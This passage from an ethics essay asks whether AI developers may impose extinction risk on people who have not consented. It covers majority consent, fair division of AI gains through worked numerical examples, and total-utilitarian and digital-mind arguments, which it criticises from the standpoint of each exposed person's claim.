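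People's Faust parameters also differ, but everyone faces the same extinction risk. If Aaronson's 2 per cent became the limit, people who would accept only 0.1 per cent could face twenty times the risk they accept. Letting the most cautious person set the limit would give her a veto. Häggström proposes that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Under a simple majority, the limit would be roughly the middle person's parameter, and almost half of humanity could face more risk than they would accept. Those people would have a particularly strong claim to a share of the gains.

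### A fair share when few people own the companies

In a hypothetical world of 100 people, two own an AI company. Its new system brings each owner a benefit of 50 and each of its 28 customers a benefit of 1. The other 70 people get nothing, and the risk imposes a loss of 0.4 on everyone. Total benefits are 128 and total losses are 40, so the system passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even though it leaves 70 people worse off.

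The owners could fix this by giving each of the 70 a benefit of 0.4. That would take 28 in total and still leave each of the two owners more than 35 ahead. When the gains from AI are this large, a developer can't reasonably object that leaving everyone no worse off would take too much of them. If the gains totalled less than 40, no way of sharing them could leave everyone no worse off, and the company should not release the system.

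But people can be left no worse off and still get less than a fair share. An equal division of the net gain would give everyone 0.88. The owners can argue that they deserve more because they supplied the money and much of the work, and investors need some reward for supplying money. That argument supports a normal return on their investment, but not keeping everything beyond it, because the project also requires everyone to bear the same risk of death. One reasonable division would therefore pay for capital and labour first and then share the rest equally, except that people who would lose the most years of life or have the least access to the benefits would get more.

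Bostrom notes that the people who take part in a successful launch, and citizens of the leading country, may gain much more than others, but he sets such questions aside in his paper. They are central to Hansson's condition. Amina's country would collect little or no tax from AI companies, so she would need some international arrangement to share in the gains, such as a fund that paid for treatments wherever people needed them.

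A company might promise to share its profits after it has built superintelligence, but by then nobody may be strong enough to make it keep the promise. It would be safer to pay something in advance, or to give people legally binding shares while governments can still enforce them. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. If the research worked, it would protect everyone exposed to the risk, including people who never use AI. But it would only reduce their loss, so they would still need some other benefit to come out ahead.

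### Total welfare and future AIs

Some defences of AI risk don't depend on what existing people gain. According to total utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leads to the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. In a simple example from Jones, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, and so does total wellbeing, so a utilitarian planner would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction for this. In another of his examples, AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, and the planner gives great weight to the future. Even with a risk aversion of 2, she would accept an extinction risk of about 91 per cent.

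A 50 per cent chance of extinction does not change the expected length of life for a newborn who would otherwise live twice as long. But if the treatments worked only from birth, everyone already alive would face that risk for other people's benefit.

The argument becomes more extreme if AIs can have wellbeing. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, discusses a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom about "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could turn resources into wellbeing much more efficiently than people can. If enough of them could exist, their total wellbeing would far exceed humanity's, and a utilitarian might risk human extinction to create them. Shulman and Bostrom's paper itself describes a compromise in which people keep 0.01 per cent of resources.

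The commentary claims that such views are common and influential at AI companies. Its evidence is fairly weak, consisting of leading employees' personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement influenced by utilitarianism, and one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with humanity being replaced by morally superior AIs. The commentary also grants that perhaps none of the leading employees it names wants humans to die out. But the argument deserves an answer regardless of who accepts it.

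Total welfare can also support caution. Häggström reports Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If extinction would prevent all those lives, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Whether total welfare favours building AI or stopping it therefore depends largely on which future beings one includes and how well one expects their lives to go.

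Maja objects that a company is risking her life without giving her enough in return, and neither sum is a reply to that objection. The fact that trillions of happy AIs may exist one day doesn't show that she gets anything. Citing them is like defending the solvent plant by pointing to Nils's profits, except that the AIs who would benefit may never exist. If developers don't build them, nobody will have missed out or have grounds to complain. By contrast, if a small risk to Maja is needed to save a million people who are already ill, each of them has a strong complaint if nobody helps.

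A utilitarian can reply that a complaint is only one person's loss, which much larger gains to others should outweigh. This view is consistent, but it rejects the requirement to justify a risk to each person exposed, and it would permit the original Russian roulette if enough spectators enjoyed it.

AIs that turn out to be sentient would have claims too, such as a claim not to be made to suffer, but respecting those claims doesn't require risking everyone's life to create the AIs. The commentary also recommends Eigenism, a theory on which people should care about others according to how closely they are connected. Eigenism would protect humanity from being replaced, but it seems a poor guide to when people may impose risks. A developer in San Francisco has few connections with Amina, so the theory would let him give her life less weight than his neighbours' lives, although his system endangers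 her just as much.
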